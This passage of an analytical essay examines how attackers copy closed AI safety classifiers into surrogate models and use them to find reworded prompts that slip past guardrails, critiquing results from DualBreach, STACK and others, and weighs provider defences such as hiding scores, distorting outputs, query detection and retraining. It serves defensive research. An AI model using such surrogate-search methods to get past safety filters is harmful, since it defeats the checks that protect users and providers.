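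The copy's advantage is much larger when the target returns only labels. If a post scores 0.90 and the threshold is 0.70, the target returns "blocked" for all 769 queries, and every estimated slope is zero. A copy trained on labels still produces smooth scores, so it has a gradient everywhere.

Noisy scores have a similar effect. If a service randomly shifts each score by as much as 0.005 in either direction, the difference between two scores can be off by 0.01. With steps of 0.01, the estimated slope can be off by 1, which equals the larger slope in the toy example. *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (2019) reports that randomising a model's outputs made two attacks of this kind fail. Someone searching on a copy gets the copy's exact gradients, although the noise would also have affected the scores used to train it.

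### From a direction to words

The count of 769 queries assumes that callers can change one number of an embedding at a time. They can't do this with a closed guardrail that accepts only text, so their realistic alternative to a gradient is to try different words.

If a blocked post has 20 words, each with 10 plausible replacements, there are 200 possible one-word changes. An outsider can test them all with 200 queries if the target returns scores, or test them locally on a surrogate without queries or gradients. A gradient predicts the effects of all 200 changes from a single backward pass, which saves computation on the surrogate but no further queries to the target. The saving grows when several words change at once. There are 19,000 ways to change two of the words, and a gradient can help narrow them down.

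The predictions can be badly wrong, because a gradient describes the effect of small changes and replacing a word is a large change. Suppose a surrogate's log-odds depend on one embedding number *z* as 4*z*², and the word in the post has *z* = 1. The slope there is 8, so the gradient predicts that a word at 0.5 would lower the log-odds by 4 and a word at −1 would lower them by 16. The first word actually lowers them by 3, and the second leaves them unchanged.

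*Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (2018) reports that its gradient-free search did better than a baseline that had the model's gradients. This comparison covers two particular methods, and newer gradient methods may well be better, but it suggests that how a search chooses words can matter more than whether it has gradients.

Gradients are even less useful for predicting the effect of rewording a whole passage. Rewording changes almost every token, and often the number of tokens, so the gradient at the original text is a poor guide to which of several paraphrases will score lowest.

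### Five conditions to compare

An evaluator needs to know how many errors the same person would have found without a trained proxy before crediting the proxy with finding them. Measuring this takes five tests on the same inputs. The pass rates below are invented examples for 100 insults sent to the toy forum.

| Condition | Insults that pass | What the change from the row above measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
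| Unmodified | 10 | – |
| Reworded without gradients | 40 | Rewording |
| Reworded, with gradients from a ready-made open-weight classifier | 46 | Gradients without any copying |
| Reworded, with gradients from a trained proxy | 49 | Copying this particular target |
| Reworded, with the target's own gradients | 60 | What the copy still lacks |

Copying the target accounted for 3 of the 39 points gained between the unmodified insults and the trained proxy. A paper that reported only those two results would make the whole gain seem to come from the proxy.

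The comparison is fair only if every condition allows the same number of attempts on the target and reviewers check that the altered posts are still insults. A stricter comparison would add a search that uses the proxy's scores but not its gradients, since scoring posts without using up attempts on the target may provide much of the benefit.

Outsiders can't run the last condition on a closed service, but researchers can choose an open-weight classifier as the target, train a proxy on its answers alone, and then use the classifier's real gradients for comparison. *DualBreach* tested three open-weight guardrails that would have allowed this, but trained proxies only for the two closed services. Yao and colleagues list easier jailbreaks as one motive for copying a guardrail, but didn't use their surrogates to search for inputs that the original chatbots would mishandle.

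### What the *DualBreach* tables measure

The table gives the *DualBreach* results by condition. Each cell lists the percentage pass rates for AdvBench, Do-Not-Answer and HarmBench, in that order, with 100 prompts from each. Llama Guard 3 is Meta's open-weight guardrail, and the experimenters also used its gradients for the two closed services.

| Condition | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI's service | Google's service |
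| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unmodified | 1, 57, 3 | 94, 86, 99 | 30, 46, 47 |
| Reworded without gradients | 97, 100, 89 | 100, 100, 100 | 37, 33, 36 |
| Reworded, gradients from Llama Guard 3 | Same as the last row | 100, 100, 100 | 45, 43, 41 |
| Reworded, gradients from a trained proxy | Not tested | Not reported | Not reported |
| Reworded, target's own gradients | 97, 100, 87 | Not available | Not available |

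Against Llama Guard 3, rewording accounted for all of the gain in pass rates. Adding the guardrail's own gradients left two pass rates unchanged and lowered the third by 2 points. This is a weak test of gradients, because the guardrail flagged only 14 of the 300 prompts after rewording, so there was little left to gain. Against OpenAI's service, rewording left no room for improvement.

Google's service is more informative because rewording mostly failed there. Rewording raised the pass rate on AdvBench but lowered it by 13 and 11 points on the other two sets, possibly because Google's categories include ordinary subjects such as health, politics and finance, and a reworded prompt may touch on more of them.

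Borrowed gradients then raised the three rates by 8, 10 and 5 points, so that 129 of 300 prompts passed, compared with 106 after rewording alone. If gradients made no difference and the prompts were independent, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 5% of the time, so the gain may well be real. But 123 of the unmodified prompts had also passed, so an attacker would have done almost as well by sending those. The gradients mostly made up for what rewording had lost.

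Borrowed gradients added little against the two other open-weight systems the paper tested, Nvidia's NeMo and Guardrails AI. The changes ranged from −1 to +4 points.

These figures also don't isolate the contribution of the guardrail's gradients, because the method simultaneously uses gradients from a language model to make a harmful answer more likely. With Llama Guard 3 in front of four language models, the average share of prompts that produced a harmful answer was 11% for unmodified prompts, 62% after rewording and 66% after adding gradients. The guardrail's pass rates didn't improve when gradients were added, so the extra 4 percentage points presumably came from the effect on the language models.

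Some of the reworded prompts that passed may also have lost their harmful meaning. The whole-system figures are a better guide because another model judged whether the answers served the original request.

In its test of the proxies, the paper reports how often rewritten prompts passed each one, but its pass rates for the real services are identical to those from the experiment with Llama Guard 3's gradients. The test therefore seems to measure whether the proxies and services treat the same prompts alike. It doesn't fill the gap in the table, because it doesn't show how many prompts would pass Google's service after a search on the Google proxy, which is the result that would matter most.

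The appendix comes closer with a test of the full method, including a trained proxy, on OpenAI's service in front of two language models. The success rate was 96% with GPT-3.5 and 91% with GPT-4, compared with 95% and 74% for an earlier method that rewords prompts without gradients. The paper attributes the advantage mainly to the proxy.

That explanation is hard to accept, because every reworded prompt in the main tests had already passed OpenAI's service without gradients, so a proxy could hardly have improved the pass rate. The two methods also reword prompts differently, and only one uses gradients from a language model. Either of these could explain the difference with GPT-4. The appendix has no results for the method's own rewording without gradients, or with gradients from Llama Guard 3 instead of the proxy. It also has no equivalent test for Google's service, where a proxy could have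 helped much more. The gain from training a proxy is therefore unknown for both services.

### Counting the queries

*DualBreach* reports an average of 1.77 queries per success, far fewer than finite differences would suggest. That figure comes from tests with Llama Guard 3, whose gradients are freely available, so the attack needed no proxy. In the appendix test that did use a proxy, the averages were 2.3 queries per success with GPT-3.5 and 3.7 with GPT-4. None of these figures includes the 1,100 or 1,600 queries needed to train a proxy on a distilled set.

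All these averages cover only successful prompts. With GPT-4 behind OpenAI's service, 9 of 100 prompts failed, and the general limit was 40 queries per prompt. If each failure used all 40, the average would rise from 3.7 to 7.7 queries per success. Both figures exclude training.

According to the paper, training adds few queries per prompt because an attacker can spread them over many prompts. With 1,000 prompts, 1,100 training queries add 1.1 queries per prompt. The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on the number of prompts.

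| Prompts attempted with one proxy | Training queries per prompt, OpenAI proxy | Training queries per prompt, Google proxy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,100 | 1,600 |
| 10 | 110 | 160 |
| 100 | 11 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 1.6 |

The experiments used 100 prompts per test set. Someone who wants an answer to one harmful question would have little reason to train a proxy. Training one makes more sense for someone who plans many attempts, provided the target doesn't change in the meantime.

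Training the proxy took 1,100 queries. Comparing it with the gradient-free method in the appendix gives a rough estimate of how many successes an attacker needs before the proxy saves that many queries. With GPT-4, the gradient-free method took 7.8 queries per success, 4.1 more than the method with the proxy, so the attacker needs 269 successes. With GPT-3.5, the proxy method saved only 0.6 queries per success, so the attacker needs 1,834. Both estimates favor the proxy because they assume it accounts for the whole difference between the methods.

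Better proxies may also require more queries. For both services, the proxy trained on the full set came closest, on average, to the real pass rates on unmodified prompts. Distillation reduced the set by 96%, which implies that the full set contained roughly 27,500 inputs. Spread over 1,000 prompts, these would add about 27 queries per prompt.

*DualBreach* points out that the queries used to train its proxy are diverse, whereas some other attacks send many variations of one harmful prompt, which a provider may find more suspicious. This is a reasonable argument for a proxy even when it saves no queries, but the paper doesn't test whether a provider would notice either pattern.

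Direct search on images can take so many queries that a copy could save an attacker a large number of them. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* cites a search on small photographs that took 17,000 queries on average. Against the text guardrails in *DualBreach*, the gradient-free method averaged between 1.5 and 7.8 queries per success, so a proxy could save far fewer.

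### Borrowed classifiers and direct access

An outsider can skip the training queries by using an existing open-weight classifier as a surrogate. *Bypassing LLM Guardrails* (2025) tested this on Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield, a closed service that returned only labels. The paper compared eight existing methods of altering text, with and without help from the confidence scores of an open-weight detector made by Protect AI.

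On 476 prompt injections, the average pass rate across the eight methods rose from 63.8% to 70.0%, and changes for individual methods ranged from −0.6 to +10.3 percentage points. On 78 jailbreak prompts, the average rose from 13.0% to 14.6%, and no method got more than three additional prompts through. *Bypassing LLM Guardrails* reports relative changes, so a rise from 9 prompts to 12 appears as 33%. It states that it tested only one closed service and that the reason for the transfer remains unclear.

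The average gain on prompt injections was about 6 points, close to the 8 points that a surrogate's gradients added on Google's service. The targets and prompts differed, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a surrogate's scores may help an attacker nearly as much as its gradients when the input is text.

Access to the target may help an attacker more than gradients or a copy. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) reports 71% success against layered safeguards with black-box access, compared with 33% for attacks developed on a stand-in model and transferred to the target. The black-box attack used the target's yes-or-no decisions directly, with no surrogate, but it also relied on knowing which safeguard had blocked each attempt. The transfer result doesn't measure what a trained copy could do, because the stand-in was a ready-made open model that had not been trained on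 the target's answers. The transfer attack also used some access, since the researchers selected the best inputs by checking them against individual parts of the target.

However, McKenzie and colleagues report that the transfer approach took 15 GPU-hours, compared with 507 for the black-box approach. They also argue that a provider monitoring its traffic would be less likely to detect the transfer approach because it sends the target far fewer queries.

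## How a provider can limit copying and its effects

To benefit from a copy, an attacker has to collect enough answers, train a surrogate that resembles the target, and find errors that the two models share, all with less effort than searching the target directly for errors. A provider can interfere with each of these steps, but most defences also have drawbacks for legitimate customers, and some work against one way of copying but not another.

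### Revealing less

The simplest defence is to return labels instead of scores. This protects simple classifiers well. Tramèr and colleagues needed about 50 times as many queries to copy a logistic regression from labels as from scores. Hiding scores is less effective against someone who starts from a pretrained language model and sends tens of thousands of queries. In the film-review experiment by Krishna and colleagues, it lowered the copy's agreement with the target by less than a percentage point.

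Hiding scores also makes a copy more valuable, because a surrogate trained on labels still gives a score for every input.

Rounding the scores is a compromise, but light rounding gives almost no protection. In the classifier with one feature, posts at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 scored 0.119 and 0.731, which put the boundary at *x* = 0.667. Rounded to two decimal places, the scores become 0.12 and 0.73, and the outsider still calculates 0.667. Rounded to one decimal place, they become 0.1 and 0.7, and the calculated boundary moves to 0.722. The outsider can still recover the lost precision by using more queries to find where the rounded score changes.

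Legitimate developers lose more from coarse answers. Suppose the forum's owner blocks insults that score at least 0.70 and sends those between 0.60 and 0.70 to a moderator. If the service rounds to one decimal place, a post reported as 0.7 may have scored anywhere from 0.65 to 0.75, so the owner can't apply the rule exactly. With labels alone, the owner can't set a threshold, and moderators can't review the worst posts first.

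Sometimes a service reveals scores to people who don't need them. The public vulnerability record CVE-2019-20634 describes such a case in Proofpoint Email Protection, a commercial email filter that put its scores in message headers, the technical data that accompany an email. According to the record, someone who collected these scores could build a copycat model, learn from it what improved an email's score, and write malicious emails that scored better. These are the same steps as in an attack on a closed safety classifier, although the record doesn't say how accurate the copy was or how many malicious emails got through. A company can easily fix this kind of leak by keeping the scores in a log for its own administrators, but a moderation service can't do the same if its customers need the scores to set their own thresholds.

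A provider can also hide which part of its system refused a request. The most successful attack by McKenzie and colleagues relied on knowing which safeguard had blocked each attempt. But developers use this information to handle refusals properly, and the Mindgard experiments suggest that outsiders can often work it out anyway.

### Distorting the answers

A provider can instead keep returning scores but alter them so that a surrogate trained on them learns incorrectly. Diao and colleagues describe an early example, the 2019 prediction poisoning method of Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, which changes the returned probabilities to distort the copier's training gradient as much as possible.

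The forum classifier shows how this can work without changing a decision. Suppose the target scores a post 0.74 and the surrogate currently gives it 0.80. Training on the true score would pull the surrogate's score down, with a pull of 0.06. If the service reports 0.86 instead, training pulls the score up with the same strength. Both reported scores are above the threshold of 0.70, so the forum still blocks the post. However, the provider doesn't know the surrogate's current score and has to guess it. With a single score, the provider can only strengthen, weaken or reverse the pull, whereas a model with 100 classes gives it many more ways to mislead.

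Kariyappa and Qureshi's adaptive misinformation (2020) distorts answers more selectively. As Diao and colleagues explain, it gives correct predictions for ordinary inputs and incorrect ones for inputs unlike those the model was built for. This suits a service whose customers send predictable inputs and whose copiers send random pictures or generated text. It doesn't suit a safety classifier well, because a new kind of attack is also an unusual input, and a deliberately wrong answer could let it through. A copier who sends realistic posts would also get mostly correct answers.

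The most detailed recent results come from Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, who adapted a method called antidistillation sampling from text generators to classifiers. The provider first trains a small model to stand in for the copier's. It then makes two versions of this stand-in by moving its parameters a tiny distance ε in opposite directions. One version agrees slightly less with the target and the other slightly more. For each class *y*, the provider computes

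Δ(*y*) = [ln *p*₋(*y*) − ln *p*₊(*y*)] / 2ε,

where *p*₋ comes from the version that agrees less and *p*₊ from the version that agrees more. If Δ(*y*) is positive, a copy that learned to give class *y* more probability would probably get worse. The service multiplies the target's probability for each class by e^(λΔ(*y*)) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The number λ sets the strength of the distortion.

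Using the same strength λ for every input also damages the target. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a strength of 0.5 lowered the copy's accuracy by 5.9 percentage points and the target's by 12.2. Releasing a slightly less accurate model would have served the provider better than using this defense.

Ullah and Khojasteh therefore limit the strength for each input so that the top answer never changes. Let gap*ⱼ* be the difference in log-probability between the top class and a rival *j*, and let *cⱼ* be the rival's Δ minus the top class's Δ. The largest safe strength is the smallest value of

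(gap*ⱼ* − *m*) / *cⱼ*

among the rivals with positive *cⱼ*. The service never goes below 0 or above the strength the provider requested. The constant *m*, set to 0.05, keeps the top class slightly ahead.

Suppose a toy classifier gives a post probabilities of 0.70 for "fine", 0.20 for "insult" and 0.10 for "advertising", and the values of Δ are 0, 1 and 3. The limit is (1.253 − 0.05)/1 = 1.20 for "insult" and (1.946 − 0.05)/3 = 0.63 for "advertising", so the service uses the smaller limit, 0.63. It then reports probabilities of 0.40, 0.22 and 0.38. The top answer is still "fine", but a copy trained on these numbers would learn that the post is almost as likely to be "advertising" as "fine". At a strength of 1, the service would have reported "advertising" as the top answer.

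The table shows the accuracy of the target and of copies trained on different kinds of answers, at the highest strength tested with this limit. Tiny-ImageNet contains photographs in 200 classes.

| Data set | Target | Copy, true scores | Copy, distorted scores | Copy, labels only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 81.4% | 51.8% | 81.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.2% | 47.3% | 30.0% | 47.0% |
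| Tiny-ImageNet | 80.1% | 47.8% | 34.5% | Not reported |

The target's accuracy did not change, but copies trained on the distorted scores were 13 to 30 points worse. Their agreement with the target also fell, from 83% to 52% on CIFAR-10 and from 49% to 31% on CIFAR-100.

But a copier can ignore the scores and train on the top answers, which the defence guarantees to leave unchanged. The last column shows that this works as well as training on undistorted scores, so the defence does not hinder a copier who knows about it, at least on the two data sets that Ullah and Khojasteh tested. They describe the result as reversing the incentive to copy from scores, which is fair, but a provider could remove that incentive by returning only labels.

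They also tested a version that gives up the guarantee for a random tenth of inputs. On CIFAR-100, this lowered the label-only copy's accuracy from 47.0% to 38.5% and the target's by 6.4 points. On CIFAR-10, the copy lost about as much accuracy as the target did. Few companies would accept that tradeoff for a safety classifier, because the extra mistakes would be missed threats or blocked customers.

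For a safety classifier with two classes, "flag" and "pass", protecting the top answer protects only the decision at a threshold of 0.5. The service could report a score of 0.91 as 0.51 without breaking its guarantee, and a forum that uses a threshold of 0.70 would then let the insult through. The provider could protect a different threshold, but its customers may each use a different one. Ullah and Khojasteh acknowledge that the distortion harms applications that use the full set of probabilities. They tested only image classifiers with 10 to 200 classes, where the method can scramble the relationships among many wrong answers. A two-class model gives the method less to scramble because it has only one wrong answer per input.

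Simple random noise is weaker than either method in one respect, because a copier can remove most of it by sending the same input many times and averaging the answers. The 2026 method avoids this by always giving the same distorted answer to the same input. Ullah and Khojasteh also cite an attack that learns to undo fixed distortions. They argue that their distortion is harder to undo because it depends on a hidden model, but they leave a formal analysis for later work.

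### Noticing the copying

A provider can look for customers who seem to be building a copy, without changing its answers. PRADA (2019), as Diao and colleagues describe it, monitors consecutive queries and raises an alarm when their distribution differs from that of normal use. One way is to measure how far each new query is from the most similar earlier one. These distances vary irregularly for posts from real people, but a program that generates queries by altering old ones may produce distances that are too small or too regular.

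Stateful detection keeps a history of each customer's queries and looks for near-duplicates. It suits direct searches, in which an attacker sends many variations of one blocked post. It will probably miss an attacker who trains a surrogate on diverse queries, as *DualBreach* did. If so, relying only on stateful detection gives attackers a reason to copy the classifier and run their searches on the copy.

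False alarms are a serious problem because copying is rare. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to a copier. A detector that catches every copier but also flags 1% of other accounts will flag about 100 innocent customers for every copier. Some of them will be developers testing the classifier before they rely on it, and their queries may look very much like a copier's.

An attacker can also divide the queries among many accounts so that each looks normal. Ullah and Khojasteh cite Anthropic's disclosure of a campaign to copy its Claude chatbot that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges, or about 670 per account. Copying a small classifier takes far fewer queries. *DualBreach* used 1,100 for its smaller OpenAI proxies. Spread over 50 accounts, that would be 22 per account, fewer than many developers send in a minute.

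Diao and colleagues propose a defence against this for text and image generators. It links the random choices behind similar queries from different accounts, so that the accounts receive related answers and collect less new information between them. Each customer still gets answers with the same statistical properties as before. The method needs randomness, which an ordinary classifier lacks because it already gives every account the same answer to the same input.

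When a safety classifier guards a chatbot, the provider can suspend accounts that trigger it often. This hinders copying because a copier has to send inputs that the classifier blocks to learn what it blocks. If half of 1,100 training queries were blocked and the provider suspended accounts after ten blocks, the copier would need 55 accounts. A moderation service can't use this rule, because its customers are supposed to send it harmful content.

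Dai and Dong (2026), in *Let Them Steal*, suggest misleading suspected copiers instead of blocking them. Their system adds hints about obscure topics to a chatbot's answers, so that a copier who bases new questions on earlier answers wastes queries on facts of little use. It reduced the copies' agreement with the target by 6.2% on average across medical, financial and legal questions. Splitting the queries among separate sessions delays detection, because part of the suspicion score depends on how long a session has lasted. The method also doesn't suit classifiers, because a label or score contains no topics for a copier to follow.

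### Charging for queries

A provider can use a proof-of-work scheme, which requires every customer's computer to solve a puzzle before it receives an answer. This makes each query take more computation and doesn't require the provider to identify copiers. Dai and Dong list such schemes among defences that typically make a service worse for legitimate users.

When copying takes few queries, requiring a puzzle or a fee for every query burdens legitimate high-volume users more than copiers. If each puzzle takes one second, a copier who needs 1,100 answers spends 18 minutes of computing time, while a forum that checks a million posts a month spends 278 hours a month. At one cent per query, the copier pays $11 and the forum pays $10,000 a month.

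Puzzles can work better if they are harder for suspicious queries. At 100 seconds each, the copier's puzzles would take about 31 hours on one processor. But the provider needs a way to recognise suspicious queries, which brings the same problems with false alarms and multiple accounts. Puzzles are therefore more useful for slowing down long searches than for preventing someone from training a small surrogate.

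### The October 2026 benchmark

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (October 2026) tested ten defences against the copying of a text generator. Three look for suspicious queries, three change the answers to make them less useful for training, three hide a watermark in the answers, and one checks whether a finished model is a copy. The benchmark includes six extraction attacks but tested each defence against at most three. The target was an open language model with 72 billion parameters, the copies started from a related model with 7 billion, and each copier sent 1,000 queries.

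To detect copying, the researchers divided the queries into batches of 50. They tested copiers who drew questions from a fixed pool, mostly taken from real chatbot conversations, and copiers who used templates and follow-up questions.

| Detector | Fixed-pool batches flagged | Generated batches flagged | Normal batches flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMD | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 4 |
| PRADA | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 4 |
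| SEAT | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 4 |

MMD and SEAT caught all the generated queries and almost none of the ordinary-looking ones. PRADA caught almost nothing. The test used only four normal batches, which is too few to estimate the false-alarm rates well. A detector that wrongly flagged half of all normal batches would still have about a 6% chance of flagging none of those four.

Changing the answers had small and inconsistent effects. The next table shows how much each method changed the copies' average accuracy, in percentage points, on six tests of knowledge and reasoning. Preference training teaches the copy to prefer the target's answers to its own.

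| Defence | Direct training | Generated follow-up questions | Preference training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Antidistillation sampling | −0.8 | −3.5 | +0.6 |
| DOGe | −1.1 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Trace Rewriting | −0.3 | −0.8 | −0.6 |

Only one change was larger than about a point, and the benchmark doesn't report how much the results vary by chance. There was also little copying to prevent. On the benchmark's measure of similarity to the target's answers, where 0 is roughly the similarity of unrelated sentences, the undefended copies scored −0.02, 0.14 and 0.04. The copies' accuracy must have come largely from the smaller model's earlier training.

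Watermarks rarely carried over to the copies in a detectable form. One watermark test gave a *p*-value of about 0.00000003, normally overwhelming evidence of a watermark, for a copy trained on answers without one. The copy trained on watermarked answers got almost the same value. The check meant to identify finished copies did worse than guessing, ranking a real copy above an unrelated model in only 2 of 12 comparisons, though the test involved just seven models.

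The benchmark also tested whether copiers could remove watermarks by paraphrasing the answers or translating them into French and back. Rewriting weakened one of the three watermark signals, but it made the copies less similar to the target in every case. Translation also lowered their accuracy by 5 to 11 points.

These results apply only partly to safety classifiers. The detectors examine queries, so the finding that they miss natural-looking questions probably applies here too. Methods that rewrite answers have no direct equivalent, because a service can't paraphrase a yes-or-no label. It could hide a watermark in its labels only by making some of them wrong. Watermarks and copy checks also work only if the provider eventually gets to test the suspected copy. A provider can test a copied chatbot that a competitor sells, but an attacker who uses a surrogate to search for errors can keep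 it on a private computer.

Limits on the number of queries may matter more for classifiers than the benchmark suggests. In the benchmark, copies trained directly on the text generator's answers were 60.7% accurate after 100 queries, 61.1% after 1,000 and 60.5% after 10,000. But in the house-number experiment, agreement rose from 79.5% with 250 answers to 94.7% with 4,000. A cap would have made that copy noticeably worse, although the copier could have made up for much of the loss with unlabelled images.

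### Making a copy less useful

A provider that can't prevent copying can try to stop errors found on a copy from working on the real classifier, for example by changing the classifier regularly. How much this helps depends on how much the new version differs from the old one. Suppose the forum's classifier has weights (3, 4), an attacker copies it perfectly, and the owner then changes the weights to (4, 3). The copy's gradient still has a cosine of 0.96 with the new classifier's, so a step chosen on the outdated copy achieves 96% of the greatest possible effect. Changing only the threshold doesn't change the gradient's direction.

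Retraining the same model with different random choices might remove some shared errors. In the clothing experiment by Jagielski and colleagues, models trained this way agreed on 67.1% of images altered to fool one of them. That result comes from a single small set of images, but if it held for safety classifiers, routine retraining would fix roughly a third of the known errors. A provider can fix more by adding known errors to the training data with the correct labels.

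Frequent updates also give an attacker less time to make up for the queries used to train a copy. By the earlier estimate for GPT-4 behind OpenAI's service, a *DualBreach* proxy needed 269 successes to save as many queries as its training had used. If an update makes the proxy useless after 100 successes, training it used more queries than it saved. But customers may have to recalibrate their thresholds after each update.

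Adversarial retraining teaches a classifier to handle deliberately altered inputs. In the early digit experiments, images that Papernot and colleagues had altered to fool a surrogate almost never fooled a target trained this way, although alterations larger than those used in training sometimes did. Text has no natural equivalent of a maximum change per pixel, since people can express the same insult in countless ways. A classifier trained on known rewordings may miss new ones, and it may start to flag harmless posts that share a style with the known rewordings.

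Using several classifiers together can help if they make different mistakes. Suppose a forum uses three classifiers that each miss 30% of harmful posts, and it blocks a post if any of them flags it. If their errors are independent, all three will miss only 2.7% of harmful posts, but if they all miss the same posts, the combination still misses 30%. Combining classifiers can also increase false positives. Three classifiers that each flag 1% of harmless posts could together block almost 3%.

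*DualBreach* tested an ensemble that combines several guardrails. The paper's strongest attack got 97%, 100% and 87% of prompts from the three test sets past Llama Guard 3, and 90%, 100% and 74% past the ensemble. The ensemble blocked 36 of the 300 prompts, compared with 16 for Llama Guard 3, but still missed 88%. The guardrails evidently shared most of their weaknesses on these prompts.

Anthropic reports much stronger results for the system that Cunningham and colleagues describe. According to their 2026 paper, more than 1,700 hours of attempts to break the system's defences showed strong protection against universal jailbreaks, which are methods that work on many harmful requests. These results aren't directly comparable with those in *DualBreach*, which used general-purpose guardrails and public test prompts, because Anthropic's system focuses on a narrower set of dangers. Anthropic also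 didn't measure whether a surrogate would have helped. The system's linear probe should still make copying harder, because outsiders can't see the internal numbers it uses.

Providers are in the best position to measure the threat, because they can compare a search on a surrogate with one that uses the classifier's real gradients. A less accurate surrogate is not necessarily less dangerous, so they could then test whether hiding scores or updating the classifier reduces the number of errors the two models share.

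### The dispute over secrecy

Keeping a classifier closed makes attacks harder, because an attacker has to either send queries that the provider can count or work with an imperfect surrogate. But it doesn't stop an attacker who is allowed to keep sending queries. The attack that McKenzie and colleagues developed through direct queries succeeded 71% of the time.

The argument against secrecy is that it also hinders honest testers. An outside researcher who wants to know how often a classifier misses threats, or whether it treats some dialects unfairly, needs many varied queries and preferably exact scores. A copier needs the same things, so query limits, account suspensions and labels without scores affect both. Distorted scores could also lead a researcher to publish false results. The public then has to rely on the company's own figures, some of which, such as Anthropic's flag rate, don't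 show how many threats got through.

Security engineers have long preferred systems that stay secure when everyone knows the design and only a key is secret. A classifier doesn't fit this principle well. Its parameters are the closest thing it has to a key, but each answer reveals a little about them, and replacing them means training a new model. A provider can still publish how the classifier works, as Anthropic has done, while keeping the parameters secret.

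The two goals conflict less if the provider gives vetted researchers more access than the public. Researchers could get exact scores, higher query limits and a version that doesn't change during their study, while the public sees only labels. A provider that decides who may test its product can exclude its critics, so an independent body could do the vetting instead. The provider could also publish error rates for each category, measured on examples that outsiders helped choose, since keeping those rates secret protects its reputation more than its users. The parameters still seem worth keeping secret for classifiers that guard against serious harm.

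### Vassilev's proof and its economic aim

Vassilev (2026), of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that no finite set of guardrails can be complete. His proof adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a finite set of mathematical rules can't prove every true mathematical statement.

The proof assumes an ideal system with unlimited computing power and prompt length. It treats a guardrail as a checker that accepts a statement only if someone supplies a proof it can verify. Vassilev first argues that a policy blocks infinitely many prompts, because anyone can lengthen a blocked prompt by adding harmless text.

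He then considers the statement "every program that outputs prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits". This must be true for infinitely many of the blocked prompts, because there are only finitely many programs of *n* bits or fewer and each outputs at most one prompt.

Suppose the checker could verify the statement for one of them. A program could go through every blocked prompt and every possible proof, stop at the first proof the checker accepts, and output that prompt. Only the number *n* changes from one version of this program to another, and it takes about log₂ *n* bits to write, or 20 bits for one million. For a large enough *n*, the whole program would be shorter than *n* bits, yet it would output a prompt that no program shorter than *n* bits can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker cannot verify any of these true statements.

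Vassilev's proof, as it stands, does not support the conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The checker can't verify a statement about how short a program for producing the prompt can be, but a guardrail has to decide whether the prompt is harmful. A guardrail that blocked every prompt would be useless, but it would let no harmful prompt through, even though its checker couldn't verify those statements either. The prompts in the proof also come from the set that the policy already blocks.

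A second version of the proof covers real systems, which limit prompt length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so in principle a large enough table could list the right decision for each one. Vassilev points out that there aren't enough resources on Earth to test them all. This is a good practical reason to expect undiscovered errors, but it doesn't depend on Gödel.

Vassilev's practical advice is sound even without the theorem, since every classifier tested so far makes mistakes. NIST's June 2026 announcement lists three parts: teams that constantly search for new attacks, regular updates to block the attacks they find, and preparations to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. He says the goal is a state in which "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources".

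For surrogates, this aim can be written as a simple condition. Let *T* be the cost of training a copy, *N* the number of successful attacks before the copy goes out of date, *v* the value of each success to the attacker, and *c* the cost of each success once the copy exists. Training a copy pays if

*N*(*v* − *c*) > *T*.

Hiding scores and limiting queries raise *T*, updates reduce *N*, and a more robust classifier raises *c*. Suppose training costs $85, the upper limit Yao and colleagues reported for their query charges, and each success is worth $1 more than it costs. The attacker needs 86 successes to make a profit, so if an update spoils the copy after 50, the attack loses money and a spammer might give up.

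Raising the cost of a copy has little effect on an attacker who values one success at $10,000, and that attacker may not need a copy at all. The provider then has to rely more on making the classifier itself hard to fool and on limiting what an attacker can do with a single success.
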